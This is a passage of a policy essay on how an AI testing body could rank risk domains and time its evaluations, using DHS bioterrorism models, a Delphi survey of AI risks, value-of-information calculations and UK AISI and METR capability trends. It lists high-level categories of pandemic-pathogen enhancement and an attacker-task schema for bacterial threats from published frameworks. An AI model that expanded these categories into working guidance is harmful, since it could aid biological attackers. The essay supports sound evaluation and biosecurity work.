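This can greatly distort estimates of a defence's value. Suppose experts think a group has a 60 per cent chance of choosing pathogen A and a 40 per cent chance of choosing pathogen B, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people with A or 8,000 with B. The expected toll of an attack is 9,200 deaths. The government then stockpiles a vaccine that cuts the deaths from A to 1,000. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 3,800, so the vaccine appears to save 5,400 lives. But if the group learns about the vaccine and switches to B, the toll is 8,000, and the vaccine saves only 1,200.

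Parnell and colleagues also argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes a real threat look trivial, and that the method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant. This argument is less convincing, because the total risk is the sum of the risks from all the paths, which can be large even when each path is unlikely. The method would have missed those attacks if experts had not imagined them or had greatly underestimated their probability, but any other method that relies on the same experts could fail in the same way.

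DHS rejected much of the criticism. Responding to a draft, DHS (2008) maintained that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when estimating the probabilities. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors, which it said had not affected the results. It also objected to the committee's alternative models, which calculate the attack that best serves the terrorists' goals instead of using experts' estimates of how likely each choice is. DHS thought these models assumed terrorists would know which choices would do the most damage, which even the US government could not always predict after years of modelling.

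DHS was right that an expert can allow for an intelligent opponent when estimating a probability. But the estimate reflects current defences, so someone must revise it when they change. A model that assumes attackers know everything errs towards the worst case. DHS suggested that such a model would have to use what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve, though it acknowledged that the data did not exist. Parnell and colleagues recommended using several models together. In its public reply to the final report, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to use whatever was credible and substantiated.

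If developers stop their models from helping with one pathogen, an attacker may turn to another pathogen, an open-weight model without safeguards, or a different kind of attack. A ranking of AI misuse risks that ignores this will overstate the benefit of each safeguard and may keep testers working on a route that attackers have already given up.

### Scored lists and Disease X

DHS ran a simpler ranking alongside its event trees, using multi-criteria decision analysis. In this method, officials choose criteria, score each danger on every one, give each criterion a weight, and add up the weighted scores. According to DHS, the simpler ranking confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the priorities from the event trees. This suggests that a government with little time could get much of the same ranking with far less work, though the agreement doesn't prove that either ranking was right, because both could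 have relied on the same mistaken beliefs.

The method's weakness is that the weights can decide the result. Suppose officials score two diseases from 1 to 5 on how easily they spread, how deadly they are and how inadequate existing treatments are. Disease A scores 5, 2 and 3, and disease B scores 2, 5 and 4. With equal weights, B leads by 11 points to 10. If ease of spread counts double, A leads by 15 to 13, even though the evidence is the same and only the officials' view of what matters most has changed. If they publish the weights, others can see this and object.

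The World Health Organization (WHO) has used criteria of this kind to make its list of priority diseases, which guides research on vaccines and treatments. The 2018 edition named diseases such as Ebola, Lassa fever and Nipah. It also included "Disease X", which the UK government describes as a potential pandemic from a still-unknown pathogen. Nobody can score Disease X for ease of spread or deadliness, but the WHO included it to encourage work on tools that scientists could adapt to a new disease, such as vaccine technologies that developers do not have to rebuild for each virus.

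The virus that causes Covid-19 was new, but two of its relatives, SARS and MERS, were on the 2018 list, and vaccine developers could build on earlier research into them. In 2024 the WHO shifted its focus from individual diseases to whole families of pathogens. Under this approach, scientists study representative members of a family so that they have a head start if an unfamiliar relative begins to infect people.

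These changes reflect a choice between preparing for named threats and building capacity that is useful against many. A stock of smallpox vaccine is ready to use and easy to count, but it does not help against influenza. Laboratories that can quickly develop a vaccine for a new virus are useful in more situations, but they take longer to produce a result, and it is hard to know in advance whether there are enough of them. The British government does both by listing named risks in its register and keeping national stockpiles and expert response teams for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services.

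A testing body has a similar choice. It could test whether a model can help someone produce one particular pathogen, or whether it can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, a skill that would help with many pathogens. Or it could pay for secure computers, access to models and staff who can write a new test at short notice, without yet knowing what the test will be for. This last option is the nearest equivalent to preparing for Disease X, and a budget divided strictly by named domain could easily leave it out.

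### What 272 experts thought of 24 AI risks

When there is no record of events, structured expert judgement can provide a starting point. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

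The research group MIT FutureTech recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. They rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. The group asked them "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030 if governments and organisations took no additional measures against AI risks. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

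The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average estimated chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
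| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

A government can learn very little from the order of these five risks, because their severity scores are within 0.05 points of one another and the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also measure only the uncertainty in the average. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks without a historical record, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

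In a separate question, every expert chose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. The category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent of the panel chose it. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth on this question but twentieth on severity, so the panel's ranking depended on the question.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. When asked to assume that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they lowered their estimates to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 7 per cent for competitive dynamics. The study did not define "practical", so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

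The people who gave these percentages do not have a proven record of forecasting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, although their definition required about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's scale is also uneven, because it treats both a loss of just over $100 billion and a million deaths as catastrophic.

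The broad categories are a bigger problem for choosing test domains. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone attacker using an ordinary AI tool. It also combines cyber and biological weapons, so a government could not use the result to decide which of the two deserves more money for tests. "Dangerous capabilities" covers some of the same skills, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or a system with the wrong goals.

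### From ranked risks to a choice of tests

The simplest improvement a testing body could make is to borrow the register's standard format. If every proposed domain came with a written worst case, a time period and a likelihood band, outsiders could dispute specific claims. The British institute could also publish weights for its three factors and check whether different weights change the ranking. The dispute over bioterrorism suggests also asking, for each domain, what attackers would do once a defence was in place. An expert panel could help fill in the estimates, provided the institute published the spread of answers as well as the average.

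Even a good ranking of risks would not show which tests should come first, partly because some serious risks do not lie in the model. The Delphi panel's top five risks include competitive dynamics, in which companies and states race to release AI systems, and power centralisation, which concerns who gains wealth and control from those systems. Giving a model a set of tasks reveals little about either. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk or test for it.

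A test is also worth funding only if it could change a decision. Ministers might already intend to require the strictest safeguards against the top-ranked danger, whatever the tests show, but to act on the fifth-ranked danger only if a test showed that models had reached a certain level of skill. The value of information could then be higher for the fifth danger than for the first, and the government might do better to pay for the fifth danger's test even though that danger is smaller.

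## When a test is worth paying for and when work must start

The value of information is the amount of money a government can expect to save by seeing a test's result before it chooses, compared with making its best choice without the test.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that models with a certain capability would cause £10bn of damage in each of two risk domains, A and B. In either domain, the government can buy protections for £1bn that avert 60 per cent of the damage. Officials put the chance that models already have the capability at 90 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B. If models lack it, there is no damage and the protections are a waste of money.

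Without protections, the expected loss is £9bn in A (0.9 × £10bn) and £1bn in B (0.1 × £10bn). Ranking them by expected loss would put A far ahead.

Without a test, the government would buy protections only if their expected savings exceeded their £1bn price. Protections save £6bn if models have the capability, so on average they save £5.4bn in A and £0.6bn in B. The government would therefore protect in A, at an expected cost of £4.6bn (£1bn for the protections plus a 90 per cent chance of the remaining £4bn of damage). In B it would do nothing and face an expected cost of £1bn.

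Suppose a perfect test tells officials whether models have the capability. In A, there is a 90 per cent chance that they do. Protections and remaining damage then cost £5bn in total. If they don't, the government spends nothing. The expected cost is 0.9 × £5bn, or £4.5bn, only £0.1bn less than before. The whole gain comes from the one case in ten in which the government avoids buying protections it doesn't need.

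In B, the perfect test has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a capability that the government would otherwise have ignored. If it does, the cost falls from £10bn to £5bn. The expected cost therefore falls from £1bn to £0.5bn, so the test is worth £0.5bn, five times as much as in A.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the test detects the capability in 70 per cent of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of models that don't. Officials should buy protections whenever the chance that a model has the capability is above one in six, because protections cost £1bn and save £6bn if it does.

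In A, the test gives a negative result 36 per cent of the time: 27 per cent when it misses the capability (0.9 × 0.3) and 9 per cent when the capability is absent (0.1 × 0.9). Even after a negative result, the chance that models have the capability is 27 ÷ 36, or 75 per cent. The government would protect against the capability whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

In B, the test gives a positive result 16 per cent of the time (7 per cent correct detections and 9 per cent false alarms). A positive result raises the chance of the capability from 10 to 44 per cent, which is enough to justify protections, and a negative result lowers it to under 4 per cent. Acting on the positive results costs £0.16bn (0.16 × £1bn) and saves £0.42bn (0.07 × £6bn), so the test is worth £0.26bn.

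| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that models have the capability | 90% | 10% |
| Expected loss without protections | £9bn | £1bn |
| Best choice without a test | Protect | Do nothing |
| Expected cost of that choice | £4.6bn | £1bn |
| Expected cost with a perfect test | £4.5bn | £0.5bn |
| **Value of a perfect test** | **£0.1bn** | **£0.5bn** |
| Expected cost with the imperfect test | £4.6bn | £0.74bn |
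| **Value of the imperfect test** | **Nothing** | **£0.26bn** |

These values exclude the price of the test, which is small by comparison. The imperfect test in B is worth about four times UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million.

### How the ranking changes with the inputs

A test is worth most when the government is least sure what to do. With these losses and prices, the value of a perfect test peaks at about £0.83bn when the chance of the capability is one in six, and falls as the chance moves away from that. If officials lowered their estimate for B from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a perfect test for B would be worth only £0.05bn, and A's test would come first.

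A test's value also depends on the price of protections. If they cost £3bn, a perfect test is worth £0.3bn in both domains. If they cost £5bn, the order reverses, and even the imperfect test is worth more in A than in B. It is worth £0.18bn in A, because after a negative result the government would not buy protections it would otherwise have bought, and nothing in B, because even a positive result would not justify buying them.

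At the original price of £1bn and with the same rate of false alarms, the imperfect test would have to detect the capability more than 98 per cent of the time before a negative result in A could justify going without protections. Few tests of AI models could meet that standard, because a model that fails may succeed with better scaffolding or more attempts. A cruder test that sometimes raises the alarm can be worth far more when the danger is improbable than when it is probable and the government needs a negative result it can trust.

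### Guessed probabilities, and uses the example leaves out

The probabilities are guesses, but officials can try a range of figures to see whether the decision changes. In B, the imperfect test is worth £0.08bn if the chance of the capability is 5 per cent and £0.44bn if it is 15 per cent. Either sum would pay for a good deal of testing, so officials who disagree about which figure is right can still agree to fund the test. Below about 3 per cent, the test is worth nothing. If some officials think the chance is 10 per cent and others 1 per cent, the calculation won't settle whether to fund the test, but it does show that they should debate the probability.

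The example also undervalues testing in A, because a government that has decided to act may not know how. Suppose two kinds of protection cost £1bn each, and only one works, depending on which step of an attack the models help with. Without a test, the government would do best to buy both. A test that identifies the useful one saves £1bn, ten times the value of the perfect test in the table. When a danger is very likely to be real, officials should therefore test which step the models make easier and how well safeguards hold, instead of testing again whether the capability exists.

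Tests can also persuade people outside government to act. After OpenAI models solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If such a result leads thousands of companies to repair their networks, it is valuable even if ministers had already made up their minds. But this benefit is hard to measure, and a testing body could claim it to justify almost any project. One safeguard is to write down, before paying for the test, who should act differently after seeing the result and how.

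### Whether someone else would build the test

A government should also subtract the benefit it would get without funding the test. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that developers or universities would build an equally good test for B in time and share the results. Public funding then adds only 20 per cent of £0.26bn, or about £0.05bn. A test worth £0.1bn that nobody else would build is a better use of the same money.

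Existing tests offer some evidence of which domains others neglect. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They chose five of the benchmarks that five large developers reported using and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

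Researchers labelled 597 of the questions by hand, marking which of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies each one tested. They then compared three language models' labels with their own and had the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the whole collection. A question could count in more than one category. The table shows some of the results.

| Capability or tendency | Questions out of 194,955 |
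|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| CBRN | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

On these figures, general benchmarks provide almost no information about cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and only slightly more about manipulation. Developers in the EU must always assess all four risks.

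The largest number in the table is misleading. Most of the questions it covers come from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and they are included because a wrong answer to a factual question is false information. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes up ignorance with a tendency to invent things.

The small numbers are also uncertain because the check on Gemini's labels reveals little about how well it recognised offensive cyber questions. If only 31 of the 194,955 questions concern offensive cyber, the sample of 597 used for the check probably contained none of them. Overall, Gemini's labels agreed well with the researchers', scoring 0.75 for capabilities on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even if Gemini missed nine out of ten offensive cyber questions, their true share would still be under 0.2 per cent.

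The choice of benchmarks limits the findings more seriously. The six benchmarks do not include the tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using. They also leave out private government tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes private sets of more than 280 questions each in biology and chemistry. It also reports that models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. A zero in the table therefore means only that these six public benchmarks omit the subject, and somebody may still be testing for it. Before paying for a new test, a funder would have to ask developers and other institutes which private tests they already have.

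### Working out the latest date to start

A simple rule gives the latest date on which work can start if the result is to arrive in time:

**latest start date = expected crossing date − lead time**

The crossing date is when models reach the level of capability at which the government would want to act.

In cyber, one way to estimate the crossing date is to track the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Suppose models can now do one-hour tasks, and officials believe the serious danger begins at 16-hour tasks. Task length must then double four times. UK AISI first estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, and later revised this to 4.7 months. Four doublings would take 32 months at the slower rate and about 19 months at the faster one.

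In this example, the lead time is 21 months: three to commission the test, five to build it, one to run it and report the results, and 12 for the government and companies to act. At the slower rate, the crossing comes in 32 months, so officials have 11 months before work must start. At the faster rate, it comes in about 19 months, so they should have started about two months ago. The two cases differ only in the estimate of the trend.

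The five-month building time has a precedent. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, the range that OpenAI's models solved. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), the institute announced in April 2026 that a model had completed an earlier range for the first time, and it published the Zero Energy result on 1 December. About eight months therefore passed between the sign that it needed a harder range and the first published result, compared with the nine months the example allows for the same stages. The 12 months for acting are more speculative, since fixing a flaw in one program takes far less time than replacing old systems across a health service.

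In the example, acting takes longer than building the test, so it is easier to shorten. Officials could draft the response while testers are still building the test. If this cut the final stage from 12 months to ten, the two-month delay would disappear. Officials cannot yet rely on AI to shorten the design work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

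### How UK AISI estimated the doubling times

UK AISI took its method from METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the model would succeed four times out of five.

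UK AISI made its estimate of an eight-month doubling time in November 2025 and published it a month later. The published chart used experts' estimates of how long each cyber task would take a person. The length of the tasks that models could complete half the time had risen from less than 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so it already thought the true doubling time might be shorter.

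The 4.7-month estimate dates from February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the estimate measures growth in the 80 per cent horizon since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, first appeared. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI had timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. To compare older and newer models, it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It then fitted an exponential curve to the best model's results at each point in time.

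The choice of period may explain part of the faster trend. The rise reported in December began in early 2023, before reasoning models existed, while the February estimate leaves out those slower years. The change in success rate does not explain the faster trend, because the November estimate was eight months at both the 50 and 80 per cent success rates.

The institute also checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model. When it left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Four doublings would then take between 16 and 20 months, so a project with a 21-month lead time would be late even at the slowest of these rates. METR's data on software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

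In May 2026, UK AISI said that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both of its trends. It could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. Officials could not calculate a new crossing date from this statement, but they had good reason to treat the 19 months in the example as optimistic.

### What the estimates cannot measure

By then, UK AISI was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not find the task length at which they began to fail, so it could not calculate a time horizon.

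METR had the same problem. In January 2026, it tried to extend the range of its measurements by increasing the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The set still had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In a March note, METR wrote that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). On 8 May, it added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

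An error of that size matters to the timing rule. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, models are one doubling closer to the danger threshold and will reach it 4.7 months sooner at the faster rate, or eight months sooner at the slower one. The threshold in the example is also 16 hours, the point where METR's measurements became unreliable, so a government that waited for a precise measurement before acting might never get one.

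METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. In the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Researchers also disagree about whether each doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. UK AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80 per cent cyber horizon at 16 minutes, which falls within the easier range. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, part of the rapid growth came from that range, and later doublings could take longer.

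The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the faster growth rate, that would move the crossing date by nearly six months.

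A broader objection is that tests exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff work with AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. He argues that test designers favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messy. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do any 16-hour job, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can choose targets that suit the model and try again after a failure.

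UK AISI also recently underestimated AI capabilities. It had predicted, according to Engadget, that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but one did the first time the institute used it.

The estimated crossing date could be too early or too late, so officials should compare what they would lose from each mistake. Starting six months too early ties up a team, and the test may be out of date before anyone needs it. Starting six months too late can mean losing the test's whole value, which is £0.26bn in B. Unless the test is extremely expensive, it makes sense to plan for the early end of the range.

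### When money should move between domains

Because these estimates can change within months, a yearly budget may lock in the wrong priorities. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in months, as Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports. A testing body could review its allocations every quarter and keep part of its budget uncommitted. It should decide in advance what would justify moving money, so that it doesn't just react to the latest headline.

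The clearest signal to start work is that a project has run out of spare time. The project in the example had 11 months to spare before UK AISI's estimate fell from 8 to 4.7 months, and was two months late afterward. That project should then take priority over a test that can wait a year, even one for a worse danger, as long as an early result would still change a decision.

A test result can also be a trigger. Suppose the imperfect test in B comes back positive, which raises the chance of the capability to 44 per cent. A negative result from a second test of the same quality, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, would lower the chance only to 21 per cent. That is still above one in six, so officials would buy protections whatever the second result, and the second test would be worth nothing. The money would do more good spent on research into which protections work, or on tests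 in another domain.

A negative result in B also frees money, but only temporarily. It lowers the chance of the capability to under 4 per cent, which cuts the value of a second test from £0.26bn to about £0.03bn. A more capable model would raise the chance again. Testers cannot simply wait for the next big launch, because capability can jump without one. UK AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier version had not, and concluded that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

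Officials should also reconsider a domain when its test is saturated, when another institute builds a good test and shares the results, or when a developer stops sharing its own. As the example showed, a cheaper protection can also change the ranking.

Moving money to a new project can delay a usable test. A team four months into a five-month build needs one more month to finish, whereas a new project would need all five. Officials should therefore compare the remaining cost and time of each project and ignore what they have already spent. Specialists usually can't change fields, so the easiest money to move is the uncommitted reserve and funding for new contracts. If the trigger is a single surprising model, officials can begin commissioning the new test straight away and use those three months to find out whether other models show the same jump before they pay for the build.

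## Narrowing a domain to capabilities that can be tested

A government that has decided to spend its next £2 million on biology still has to specify which biological capabilities to test. If it ordered a test of "biology", a contractor could supply a thousand textbook questions, and a model could answer them all without being any use to an attacker. A low score on a broad test can also make a model look safer than it is. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers only a quarter of the questions in a large test correctly, but whose correct answers together give fairly full instructions for one task an attacker must complete. "Cyber" is just as broad as "biology", since it covers everything from a fraudulent email to an attack on a power station.

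### From an attacker to a threshold

To narrow a domain, testers build a threat model. They choose an actor, describe the harm that actor might cause, and list the steps the actor would have to complete. Next they look for the bottleneck, the step that now stops most people who would try. They work out what an AI model would have to do to remove that bottleneck, write a test for that capability, and set the result at which somebody must act.

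Two published examples follow most of this sequence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes sample wording about novices who want to make a biological weapon. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The table fits both to the sequence, but the steps and the threshold in the biology column are illustrative additions.

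| Decision | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 | A technical non-expert |
| Harm | Making an agent from the most dangerous tier of a US government list | An attack on critical national infrastructure |
| Steps | Planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work, release | Finding a weakness in a system, then exploiting it |
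| Bottleneck | Specialised laboratory techniques | The skill to find and exploit weaknesses |
| Capability | Giving PhD-level advice on those techniques in an accessible way | Finding or exploiting weaknesses for the user |
| Test | Troubleshooting questions about virology experiments | Capture-the-flag challenges |
| Threshold | The model answers as well as specialists do | With the model, the user performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice |

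The choice of actor affects every later row. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a small extremist cell would struggle to obtain and use any biological agent, while a state might want help with industrial production or with creating a new agent. A test of advanced biological design is therefore useful for assessing the threat from a state, but not very useful for assessing the threat from a small cell.

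Thresholds are hard to write because nobody can directly test the outcome that matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the threshold of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which includes enabling "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. Testers cannot ask volunteers to try this. G42 instead proposes starting with public question sets, followed by comparisons with experts and, more ambitiously, uplift studies in a realistic but safe laboratory. Someone still has to decide which result in a safe experiment corresponds to the dangerous outcome.

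### The case for putting pandemics first

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) propose choosing which biological capabilities to test by the size of the harm they could cause. They argue that nobody could test a model for its contribution to every possible accident or misuse, and that trying would hold back too much research and public-health preparation. They would start with capabilities that could lead to a human pandemic, or to something similar in animals, plants or the wider environment. A pandemic keeps growing and there may be little chance of stopping it, whereas the harm from a toxin or a germ that doesn't spread between people is self-limiting, even if it kills many.

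This departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which pays more attention to small, common accidents. In an invented example, a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people from 1 to 3 per cent, and the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 5 million from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. The first change adds one expected death a year and the second adds 50, even though the second increase in probability is 2,000 times smaller. But nobody can measure a change from one to two in 100,000, and the true increase might be zero if the people who want a pandemic have no laboratory.

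Pannu and colleagues took their first list of capabilities from earlier American guidance on "dual-use" research, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications. The list had seven categories. The journal version, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, follows a US policy of May 2024 and has 13, in two groups. Nine cover dual-use research in general, such as making a toxin more poisonous or a germ harder to detect. The other four concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the paper gives these priority:

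- making a pathogen spread more easily between people;
- making it cause more severe disease in people;
- helping it to evade human immunity;
- creating, reconstructing, using or transferring a potential pandemic pathogen, including one that humanity has eradicated.

For each category, the paper gives examples of what an AI model might contribute. Only one of these examples, generating forms of a virus that escape immunity, had been fully achieved and scientifically validated by 2025.

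The preprint also matches possible AI developments to barriers that the US National Academies identified in 2018, before modern language models. Some were practical laboratory problems, which a language model might ease by helping someone work out what went wrong. Others were gaps in knowledge, such as the limited understanding of what a new pathogen's genome needs in order to work. Models trained on genetic data might one day fill some of those gaps. The two kinds of barrier therefore call for different tests, with written questions for language models and computational tasks for models that produce genetic sequences.

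Pannu and colleagues want these tests to assess capabilities rather than specific pathogens or threat scenarios. Lists of named pathogens become outdated because researchers can now combine parts of different organisms, and people who rely on a list may not look for dangers that aren't on it. Pannu and colleagues also cite an earlier National Academies panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists would misuse biology.

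This only partly conflicts with starting from an actor and a harm. Putting pandemics first already means choosing a harm, and according to the preprint, the danger of any one capability depends on how it combines with others. Testers can use scenarios to decide which capabilities matter, then write tests that don't depend on one pathogen. But they can't tell from a list of capabilities alone what limits a particular actor. For example, a model that designs a more transmissible virus helps only actors who can make it.

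### Materials, skills and laboratories

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) want researchers to analyse the whole "biorisk chain", from a person's intention, through an idea and the biological data for it, to producing, testing and releasing a living agent. Information comes early in this chain. An attacker also needs materials, hands-on skills and a laboratory, and Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. The early uplift studies they reviewed dealt with information and planning, and they found no experiment that measured how a model's information affected the later steps.

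Their conclusion that AI posed no immediate biological risk was about 2024 models and is weak evidence about today's. Their criticism of the method has remained more relevant, because a test of knowledge alone cannot show how much more likely an attack has become.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a tool can be dangerous without carrying an attacker through the whole chain of steps in an attack. It relies on a mathematical argument by Sandberg and Nelson that making several steps easier raises the chance of success, because it effectively shortens the chain. The paper concludes that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, could plausibly ease four of the seven steps, although this is a subjective judgement and not an experimental result.

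A calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose an attack has seven steps, and an attacker who reaches any one of them has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. If a model raises the chance of completing four of the steps to 75 per cent, the overall chance becomes 0.75⁴ × 0.5³, or about 4 per cent, which is about five times as high. The model has not completed any step for the attacker, so the reply is correct but incomplete.

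If one of the other three steps, such as laboratory work, has only a 1 per cent chance of success, the attacker's overall chance starts at about one in 6,400. The same help with the four steps still multiplies that chance by five, but only to about one in 1,300. Help that raised the laboratory step alone from 1 to 50 per cent would bring the overall chance to one in 128. If the attacker has no way of getting into a laboratory at all, help with the other steps adds nothing. The dispute is therefore about how hard the hardest step is, and for whom, so a testing body should identify that step before it commissions any tests.

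*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, recommends designing each task to match one step on a pathway to harm, so that the results together help estimate whether a model could complete the entire pathway. It also recommends precisely specified human baselines. The estimate for the whole pathway still depends on how failures at different steps are related. A model that succeeds at each of three steps half the time might complete all three in one attempt out of eight if its failures are independent, or in one out of two if the same weakness causes them all.

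### Deriving questions from an attacker's tasks

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework of Ackerman and colleagues is the most detailed public attempt in these sources to turn a map of an attack into a test. It covers only bacteria so far. The map, which they call the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, begins with the decision to use a biological weapon and runs through to the attack, with the attacker's efforts to avoid detection spanning every stage. They chose the word "schema" over "chain" because their experts found that attackers can loop back or take alternative paths. The framework has five levels:

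| Level | What it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Broad areas of activity, such as acquisition or production | 9 |
| Elements | Parts of a category | 27 |
| Tasks | Specific activities that contribute to an element | 117 |
| Queries | Questions an attacker might ask to complete a task | 1,361 |
| Prompts | The exact wording given to a model | Left to later work |

Ten biosecurity specialists reviewed a draft of the top two levels and then identified the tasks. They marked each task as essential or helpful, and recorded whether it applied to every attack or only to certain agents, aims or routes. This lets one map cover both a state and a lone extremist, even though they need different parts of it. The specialists also guessed how much AI could help with each task.

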